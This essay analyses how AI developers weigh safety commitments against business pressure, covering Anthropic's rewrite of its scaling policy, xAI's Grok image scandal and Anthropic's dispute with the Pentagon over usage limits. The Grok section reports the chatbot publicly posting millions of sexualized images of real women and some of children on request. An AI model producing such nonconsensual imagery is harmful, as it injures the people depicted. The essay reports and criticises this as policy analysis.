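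There is no sign so far that Anthropic has relied on marginal risk in a Risk Report. When the first one came out in February, Karnofsky thought the company had not yet gone ahead with any high-risk system. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, on claims about the models and the precautions around them. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and a company that believes the danger is low doesn't need to argue that its rivals would cause the harm anyway. On the danger from automated research, an outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low.

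### The collective-action argument

In the policy itself, Anthropic justifies the rewrite by citing a collective-action problem, a situation in which nobody can get a good result by acting well alone. It argues, roughly, that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic concludes that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe.

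A pause by Anthropic helps only if the risk it avoids from its own work is greater than the resulting increase in risk from everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model would add 3 chances in 1,000 of a catastrophe. If Anthropic stops, its customers move to less careful rivals, its research slows and policymakers listen to it less. If these effects add 4 chances in 1,000, the pause raises the total risk by 1 in 1,000, but if they add only 1, it lowers the total by 2 in 1,000.

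The logic is sound, but it can't support a conclusion without some idea of *d*, which nobody can measure. People who work at a leading developer also have strong incentives, financial and otherwise, to believe that the world would suffer if their company fell behind. *d* could even be negative. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky, however, thinks that in the present political climate a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for rivals to raise money and hire. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but says he can't define them well enough to promise one.

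Karnofsky also differs from the company in that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, some developers would keep going even if they were assured that the others would stop. This supports his case against pausing alone, but it also lowers the value of Anthropic's conditional promises, since the scenario in which every serious competitor is careful may never occur.

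### A promise withdrawn in advance

Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, and this wording was still in the policy in July 2026. So no particular rival had forced the company to drop its promise. The company also didn't need to drop the promise to prepare for such a rival, because the 2024 footnote already covered that case.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for not waiting until Anthropic had to use the footnote's exception. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one to do whatever made risks very low and one to do what was ambitious but achievable. A last-minute change would have looked worse than a considered revision. He also doubts that using the exception would have caused the public alarm its designers hoped for. Other developers might instead have learned that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient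 without anyone reacting.

These are reasonable points about running a policy, but they have little to do with collective action. Karnofsky himself says the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. The policy had required things he considered unachievable on the likely timetable, such as protecting models against the hackers of powerful states. Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except to pause development, potentially for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

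Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to the update was "rather negative", found that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards. The ASL-3 filters and security measures remained, and Anthropic now promised explicitly to keep them whatever rivals did. It had weakened only its commitments about the future. That change still matters, because a promise to delay can influence what a company does long before the delay is due. Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted that the company would really pause.

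This case gives little support to the charge that a developer dropped a safeguard that was good for business, because stopping for years while competitors continued would almost certainly have hurt Anthropic. Karnofsky doesn't claim otherwise. He wants safety policies to get the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and thinks a company that gave business needs almost no weight would soon be uncompetitive. These are business grounds, though he offers them as a means to reducing risk.

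The claim that keeping unilateral commitments is good business is much more plausible for smaller promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or to a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. They judge that such promises would burden the company relatively little. Neither competition from a careless rival nor the prospect of ruin justifies leaving them out.

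Karnofsky's account of the safeguards that worked also casts doubt on the view that commercial motives are enough to get precautions adopted. He believes Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with certain weapons better than they would have without something very like the policy. Achieving this required building filters into production systems, keeping them cheap to run, handling complaints from customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and persuading companies that resell the models to apply the same rules. Many of the people who had to help had other priorities. If the filters had obviously paid for themselves, the company would have needed less pressure to build them. This suggests that a written promise can get a safeguard built when commercial motives alone would not, though it doesn't prove that the filters lose money, since large firms neglect plenty of profitable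 projects.

### The people who relied on the promise

The angriest objections came from people who follow Anthropic closely and thought it had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Some of them said Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. Mowshowitz reproduces an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

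After the rewrite, Hubinger maintained that he had been explaining where the policy's lines were, not promising that they would never change. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." He wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that any loosening is dishonorable.

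Habryka agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable", and he doesn't want the company to pause merely because it once said it would. He objects that Anthropic benefited from a promise it should never have made, and he thinks it ought to answer for breaking it. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, since quietly rewriting the policy just before a release would have been worse, but he thinks people should now treat the company's commitments as statements of intent.

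Karnofsky addresses whether the change was wise better than he addresses this complaint. A right to amend a document differs from a condition within it. A reader who knew about the 2024 footnote would have expected Anthropic to keep its safeguards until a rival crossed a threshold without them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may cross the threshold first, without a strong argument that the risk is contained, if it lacks a clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful.

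Any business justification for breaking the promise should also account for the harm to the company. If responsible practices attract recruits, as Amodei reports, then dropping a promise makes the company less attractive to them and its next promise less persuasive. Anthropic's critics noticed this at once, and several compared the change with an earlier episode in which employees had told people that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

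### Thresholds that nobody wants to declare

The best argument for the change is probably that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop alone. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and didn't want it to grow.

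A decision two weeks before the policy rewrite shows how the difficulty arose. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. As a precaution, the company wrote a report on the risk of sabotage. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed that threshold and kept only the higher one.

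The footnote on rivals would not have solved the problem. Williams and Freund observe that a company that needed it to keep going would be tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest admission to a commitment that nobody will follow.

Removing the penalty was one way to deal with Anthropic's bias in judging itself. Another was to let someone else decide whether it had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 moved slightly in this direction by requiring an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Karnofsky explains that the company had almost no experience of such reviews and found it hard to identify reviewers without conflicts of interest. Ideally, he would have made the requirement apply somewhat earlier. Meanwhile, Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress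 and chooses what to redact.

The record since then offers some support for Karnofsky. On July 8, a week before the date that the August Risk Report covers, Anthropic revised the remaining threshold. It would no longer count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway improvement, which had been hard to define. In the August report, it put the acceleration at less than double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not.

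Then, in a stock-market filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Such a statement might have stopped the company's work under the old policy, but under the new one it mainly requires Anthropic to record and monitor AI development, improve security and report on the results. These lighter consequences may have made the admission easier, or Anthropic's research may have sped up too much to deny. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts from METR's assessment.

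The declaration doesn't clearly bring Appendix A into force. The appendix refers to highly capable models, and Anthropic said the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Even if such a model is imminent, Anthropic would have to delay only if it was well ahead or all its serious competitors were demonstrably safe.

### An excuse for other companies

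By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's, many of them modeled on it. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing, without copying the Risk Reports and Roadmaps that Anthropic added to compensate. Mowshowitz, whose concern is more general, expects developers to use the behavior of "one of the other guys" as a nearly universal excuse to go ahead whenever holding back would be costly.

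Karnofsky answers that little is at stake, because he doesn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly under a policy of this kind. He thinks a company that never cared about the promise would abandon it when it began to hurt the company, and that this would discredit safety policies. He hopes that others will imitate the new documents, and that outsiders will compare their quality and embarrass the companies with weaker ones.

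His answer is stronger on pauses than on lesser safeguards. Few boards would halt their main business for years because of a voluntary policy, whatever Anthropic did. But a company deciding whether to pay for better security could easily be swayed by learning that the developer best known for caution had moved the same measure into a list of recommendations. This influence would be hard to detect, since no company is likely to announce it. OpenAI, at least, didn't need the example, because it had published its own clause on rivals ten months earlier.

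Williams and Freund add that a company which cites a collective action problem to explain the limits of its commitments should campaign harder than others for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026 they thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument called for. Amodei's legislative proposals that November partly answered their criticism.

### The policy since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0 without restoring the promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic can still stop development whenever it thinks fit. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 adjusted the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, changed the research threshold and reduced the group that sees fully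 unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2, 2026.

Anthropic has meanwhile used its discretion to delay its latest frontier model by six weeks so that researchers could develop new protections, a decision it announced on November 30 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models while safety measures caught up with development.

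In April, Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks may be too short to count. It is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old policy might demand, so the delay doesn't refute his case against that policy. But it suggests that Anthropic can survive waiting a month or two without a guarantee that everyone else will wait too. The collective-action argument gives it much less reason to refuse a binding promise to wait that long.

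## xAI's Grok image tool and the cost of loose limits

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their exceptions in case a careless rival left them little choice. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a rival with looser limits, which it offered as a reason to choose its chatbot, Grok. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus that Musk's rocket company filed after buying xAI in February 2026, describes a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, both meant to give users "greater flexibility and control". In the same passage, SpaceX warned investors that such modes could produce nonconsensual imagery.

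If loose limits attract customers, a developer that tightens them will lose business, which is a real business reason not to. xAI unintentionally tested this idea in December 2025 and January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and children on an enormous scale.

### What Grok allowed

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owned. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a short request, such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. People had been doing this since at least May 2025. On December 29, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

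Grok didn't reliably refuse requests to undress real people in pictures, and there was no barrier between making a picture and publishing it. Chatbots usually return a picture only to the person who asked for it. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, said that earlier "nudifying" tools had never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

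The evidence about rivals' limits is less exact. Invezz (2026) described Grok as having fewer safeguards than many mainstream chatbots. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that people suing xAI claim it left out "industry-standard guardrails", but their complaint doesn't prove this. xAI could hardly have blamed competitors for its own loose limits, and it doesn't appear to have done so.

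It isn't clear that anyone at xAI weighed the safeguard and rejected it. Vergnolle, who has studied the case under EU law, writes that Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. With a team that small, neglect is about as plausible an explanation for the missing limits as strategy.

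### Counting the pictures

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Their data came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They took 525,000 of the images, used one AI model to find those that showed women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, sexualized women.

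Ahmed's center examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced from December 29 to January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which implies a total of about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, for an estimated total of more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

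The center is not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and Musk's side appealed. But the newspaper's separate count was of the same order of magnitude, and the center's figure was higher partly because it used a broader category that included men and children. The center also counted swimwear as revealing. Neither method could establish whether the people pictured had consented or whether the pictures were illegal.

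Even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million pictures were harmful, that would be 180,000. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still pictures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in number makes it hard to argue that Grok added little harm because people could have gone elsewhere. Many of Grok's users had probably never visited such a forum and made the pictures because the tool was already in front of them.

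### What xAI changed

On January 8, X restricted image creation through Grok's account to people who paid for premium features. The number of images fell sharply, but the restriction also made the tool a benefit of subscribing. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could still edit images and digitally undress people.

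On January 14 X announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. xAI also said it stopped users from generating such pictures where they were illegal, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. When Conger and colleagues looked the following week, Grok did not fulfill most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could go on making sexual content in private.

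xAI restricted image generation there to subscribers in March. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Reuters reporters found that Grok would sexualize people even after a user had said that they didn't consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

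### What the company gained

X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on January 6 that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the site's history. Bier didn't mention Grok's images, and traffic on X can rise for many reasons, including news and arguments.

SpaceX's figures for Grok cover a longer period. The company reported in its prospectus that Grok's features had 89 million monthly users at the end of December and 117 million at the end of March, a 31% rise. The combined audience of Grok and X grew by about 30 million over the same months, slightly more than Grok's 28 million, so the totals don't show how many of Grok's new users were already on X.

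It is hard to credit the undressing craze with this growth, because X's stricter rule was in force for about eleven of the quarter's thirteen weeks and Grok kept gaining users. Some may have come for the pictures and stayed for something else. SpaceX also disclosed periods when Grok's downloads and activity fell, which it attributed to rivals' releases, its own update cycle and changes in what users wanted.

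The growth in users brought in little money at first. SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a quarterly average of $800 million in 2025. Advertising tends to be weak after Christmas, which may hide some improvement. There don't seem to be public figures on how many people subscribed in January to keep using the image tool.

The largest gain might have been in the company's value. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, though they have not proved it. A higher value would have mattered a good deal, because SpaceX bought xAI, and X with it, a few weeks after the episode.

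### What it has paid so far

Within days, three governments blocked Grok: Indonesia on January 10, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. All three had restored access by February 1, Malaysia and the Philippines after the company added safeguards or promised to. The blocks were serious enough to get a quick response from the company, but too short to have cost it much revenue.

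The larger regulators have been much slower. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened a case against X on January 12. It said the law gave it no power over xAI itself and only limited power over pictures that people make with a standalone chatbot, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom therefore had the least authority over Grok's app and website, where xAI had left the limits loosest.

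According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. As of October, it had not issued a provisional finding, which must come before any penalty, and it promised another update by the end of the year.

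Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% figure would be about $320 million if it were based on the AI division's 2025 revenue, and almost $1.9 billion if it were based on SpaceX's.

The European Commission had not decided its own case by December 3. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In February, Ireland's data protection authority opened a separate inquiry into how Grok uses Europeans' personal data. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December, so a company launching a similar feature now would face a clearer prohibition.

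Canada's privacy commissioner went further than the British and European regulators and concluded in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law. Irish police had 244 investigations open by March, about half of them into child sexual abuse material.

In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation in January, and 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over sexual images that a Grok user made from pictures of them, and the city of Baltimore sued later that month. SpaceX's prospectus also mentions proposed class actions. None of these cases appears to have produced a large settlement or judgment by early December.

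SpaceX's accounts contain the best available estimate of what it expects to pay over Grok's pictures, though the estimate also covers other disputes. Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, report that the company had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about the pictures. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) gives the figure as $354 million by August. The fall could mean that SpaceX had paid some claims or become more optimistic. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, lists privacy and patent disputes among the company's legal costs, so Grok's share is unknown. The estimate may also leave out fines that regulators have yet to propose, because accountants count only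 losses that are probable and that they can estimate.

Other possible losses have mostly not happened. American lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores, but the two companies don't seem to have done so, and SpaceX's prospectus lists removal only as a risk. SpaceX also warned of a backlash from advertisers but didn't estimate how much it could lose. Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and none is known to have canceled work over the pictures. An agency that objected to Grok would still have needed rockets, which are hard to buy elsewhere.

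### Whether the missing limit would have paid

A cynic could argue that xAI gained more from the attention than it lost. In April, SpaceX was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). If the attention raised that value by only about 0.03%, the gain would have covered the $530 million reserve. SpaceX completed the largest initial public offering on record in June, SiliconANGLE reported in *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026).

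By the same arithmetic, a 0.03% fall in value would have doubled the loss. Nobody could detect an effect that small in the share price of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Investors who bought the shares may have disliked Grok's record but wanted the rest of the business.

The merger makes the case harder to interpret in another way, because the AI division's revenue can grow without Grok doing well. ICT Business describes a division that combines Grok, X and cloud infrastructure, and some of its income comes from renting computers to Anthropic. The merger also made the penalties easier to bear. A reserve of $530 million is about a sixth of the AI division's 2025 revenue, and it would have been hard for xAI to absorb alone, since the division was already losing billions. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in the second quarter of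 2026, so $354 million would cover about two days of that spending.

xAI's penalties may also be heavier than most developers should expect. Grok published its pictures under its own name, with the request attached, so victims could find them and researchers could count them. Someone who got help from a chatbot with a weapon would leave far less evidence. Yet even with this much evidence, the British and European regulators had reached no decision after almost a year. A developer whose safeguards failed less visibly might pay nothing at all.

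None of this shows that the safeguard xAI lacked would have hurt its business. xAI could have kept the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes for invented characters and rude jokes while refusing to undress real people. This narrower limit seems unlikely to have lost it much business, since X introduced a version of it about two weeks after the surge began and Grok's audience continued to grow. If each subscriber brought in a profit of $100 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the undressing feature would have needed to attract about 3.5 million subscribers for a year to cover $354 million. That is one in eight of the users Grok gained that quarter, most of whom probably came for other reasons.

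Refusing to sexualize real people would probably have been good business for xAI, given the lawsuits and the blocks, though the accounts can't prove it. The case is much weaker evidence against permissiveness in general. xAI left its own app and website looser for months after the scandal, which suggests it either thought some customers wanted them that way or saw little risk in leaving them alone.

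## Anthropic's refusal to lift usage limits for the Pentagon

In January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the American military would use Grok, which three governments blocked that same month over its lack of limits. He also ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses that might be lawful. The pressure to weaken its safeguards therefore came from a customer that could punish the company for keeping them.

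### The contract and its two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That maximum averages $100 million a year, about 3% of what Anthropic earned from its business interfaces in 2025.

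The military's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the public one. Agencies could use it to analyze foreign intelligence or carry out offensive hacking, for example. Anthropic's terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human deciding to.

Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit, so the limits could lower risk only if the Pentagon kept its word. The limits were also narrow. In June 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have violated its limits.

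### The ultimatum

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the whole department. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping those two. So it did weaken some safeguards for this customer, and the prospect of more business may have helped persuade it.

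Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, more than its analysts could ever read, and a model could assemble them into profiles. He also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill people. In his public refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make AI weapons systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

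Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. By Lin's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to lift the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

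Amodei refused on February 26, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei more draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

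### Rivals that accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The deal reportedly lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought, though OpenAI and the Pentagon apparently agreed on some kind of "safety layer". In a message to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about it. After the message leaked, he apologized for it in Anthropic's March 5 statement. The Pentagon had also contracted Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for GenAI.mil.

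The Pentagon had so many alternatives to Claude that Anthropic's limits may have prevented few of the uses the company objected to. Anthropic could have made a marginal-risk argument for lifting them, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 clause, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The argument would have had some force for surveillance, where another model could probably do much the same work. It would have been weaker for weapons if Claude was the most capable model available, because the Pentagon might have trusted a less capable model with fewer decisions.

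In March and April, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" about the technology. They were objecting to the government's treatment of a competitor, which isn't quite the same as objecting to their employers' contracts.

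### The government's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that decisions about military use should rest with a president whom voters can remove, rather than with Amodei, whom nobody elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If only a few companies can build the best models, and each writes its own list of forbidden uses, together they set part of a country's defense policy without a mandate. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't be certain of its operations when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

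As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles can hardly wait for Anthropic to answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

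This is a good argument for not buying Claude on Anthropic's terms. Amodei accepted that, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But it hardly justifies forbidding a defense contractor to use Claude in, say, its civilian payroll department. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, similarly saw real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor but thought the government's response had serious legal problems.

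The appeal to democracy can also support Anthropic's position, since Congress is elected too. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei argued that Congress should set formal limits because the technology had advanced faster than the law. Until it does, somebody has to decide about uses that legislators never considered. Although the Pentagon can fairly object that Anthropic was enforcing a law Congress hadn't passed, any supplier may decline to sell something, and Anthropic's limits bound the Pentagon only while it chose to be a customer.

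### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The Northern District of California considered the older statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

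The government's account of the danger had also changed. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and nobody rebutted this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

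The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered a broader 2018 statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, and was reluctant to manage the military's AI purchases during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by a 2-1 vote. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the statute to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny some of its functions, even "with noble intentions". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever.

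Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions didn't qualify. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December, so only one of the two designations remains in force.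 The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's most direct loss was the Pentagon agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, although government lawyers argued before Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended. It isn't clear how much of the $200 million Anthropic had already received.

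The possible losses were far larger. In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He thought the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions". If all those actions stood, he expected revenue from defense contractors and related clients to fall by 50% to 100%.

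Some customers reacted at once. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban* lists three that Anthropic's lawyer described in court:

- a financial services firm that halted talks over a $50 million contract;
- a pharmaceutical company that wanted to shorten its contract by ten months;
- a financial technology company that halved a $10 million contract and explicitly blamed the dispute.

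More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The venture firm 1789 Capital, which has ties to Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though Anthropic would have had to give up shares in return.

The two deals with known values add up to $55 million in lost or endangered sales, far less than the billions Rao forecast. The forecast was made to support a request for emergency relief, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to stress its potential losses. It also assumed that the ban on dealings with contractors would last. Lin's injunction stopped the ban within a month, so most of the predicted loss may never have happened.

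Some of the damage could still be to come. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it simpler to drop the products than to prove that it never uses Claude in its military work. Anthropic's legal bills for two cases are probably trivial compared with any of these sums.

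### What it gained

The refusal won Anthropic some unusual allies. On April 22 alone, 15 groups filed briefs on its side in Washington, among them former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and civil liberties groups. The docket shows one brief for the government, from Thayer. Much of the support for Anthropic, however, was for limits on government power. The trade associations that backed it, for example, feared that the same could happen to their own members.

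Sympathy among rivals' employees might also help Anthropic recruit. But signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs, so the briefs don't show how many engineers moved.

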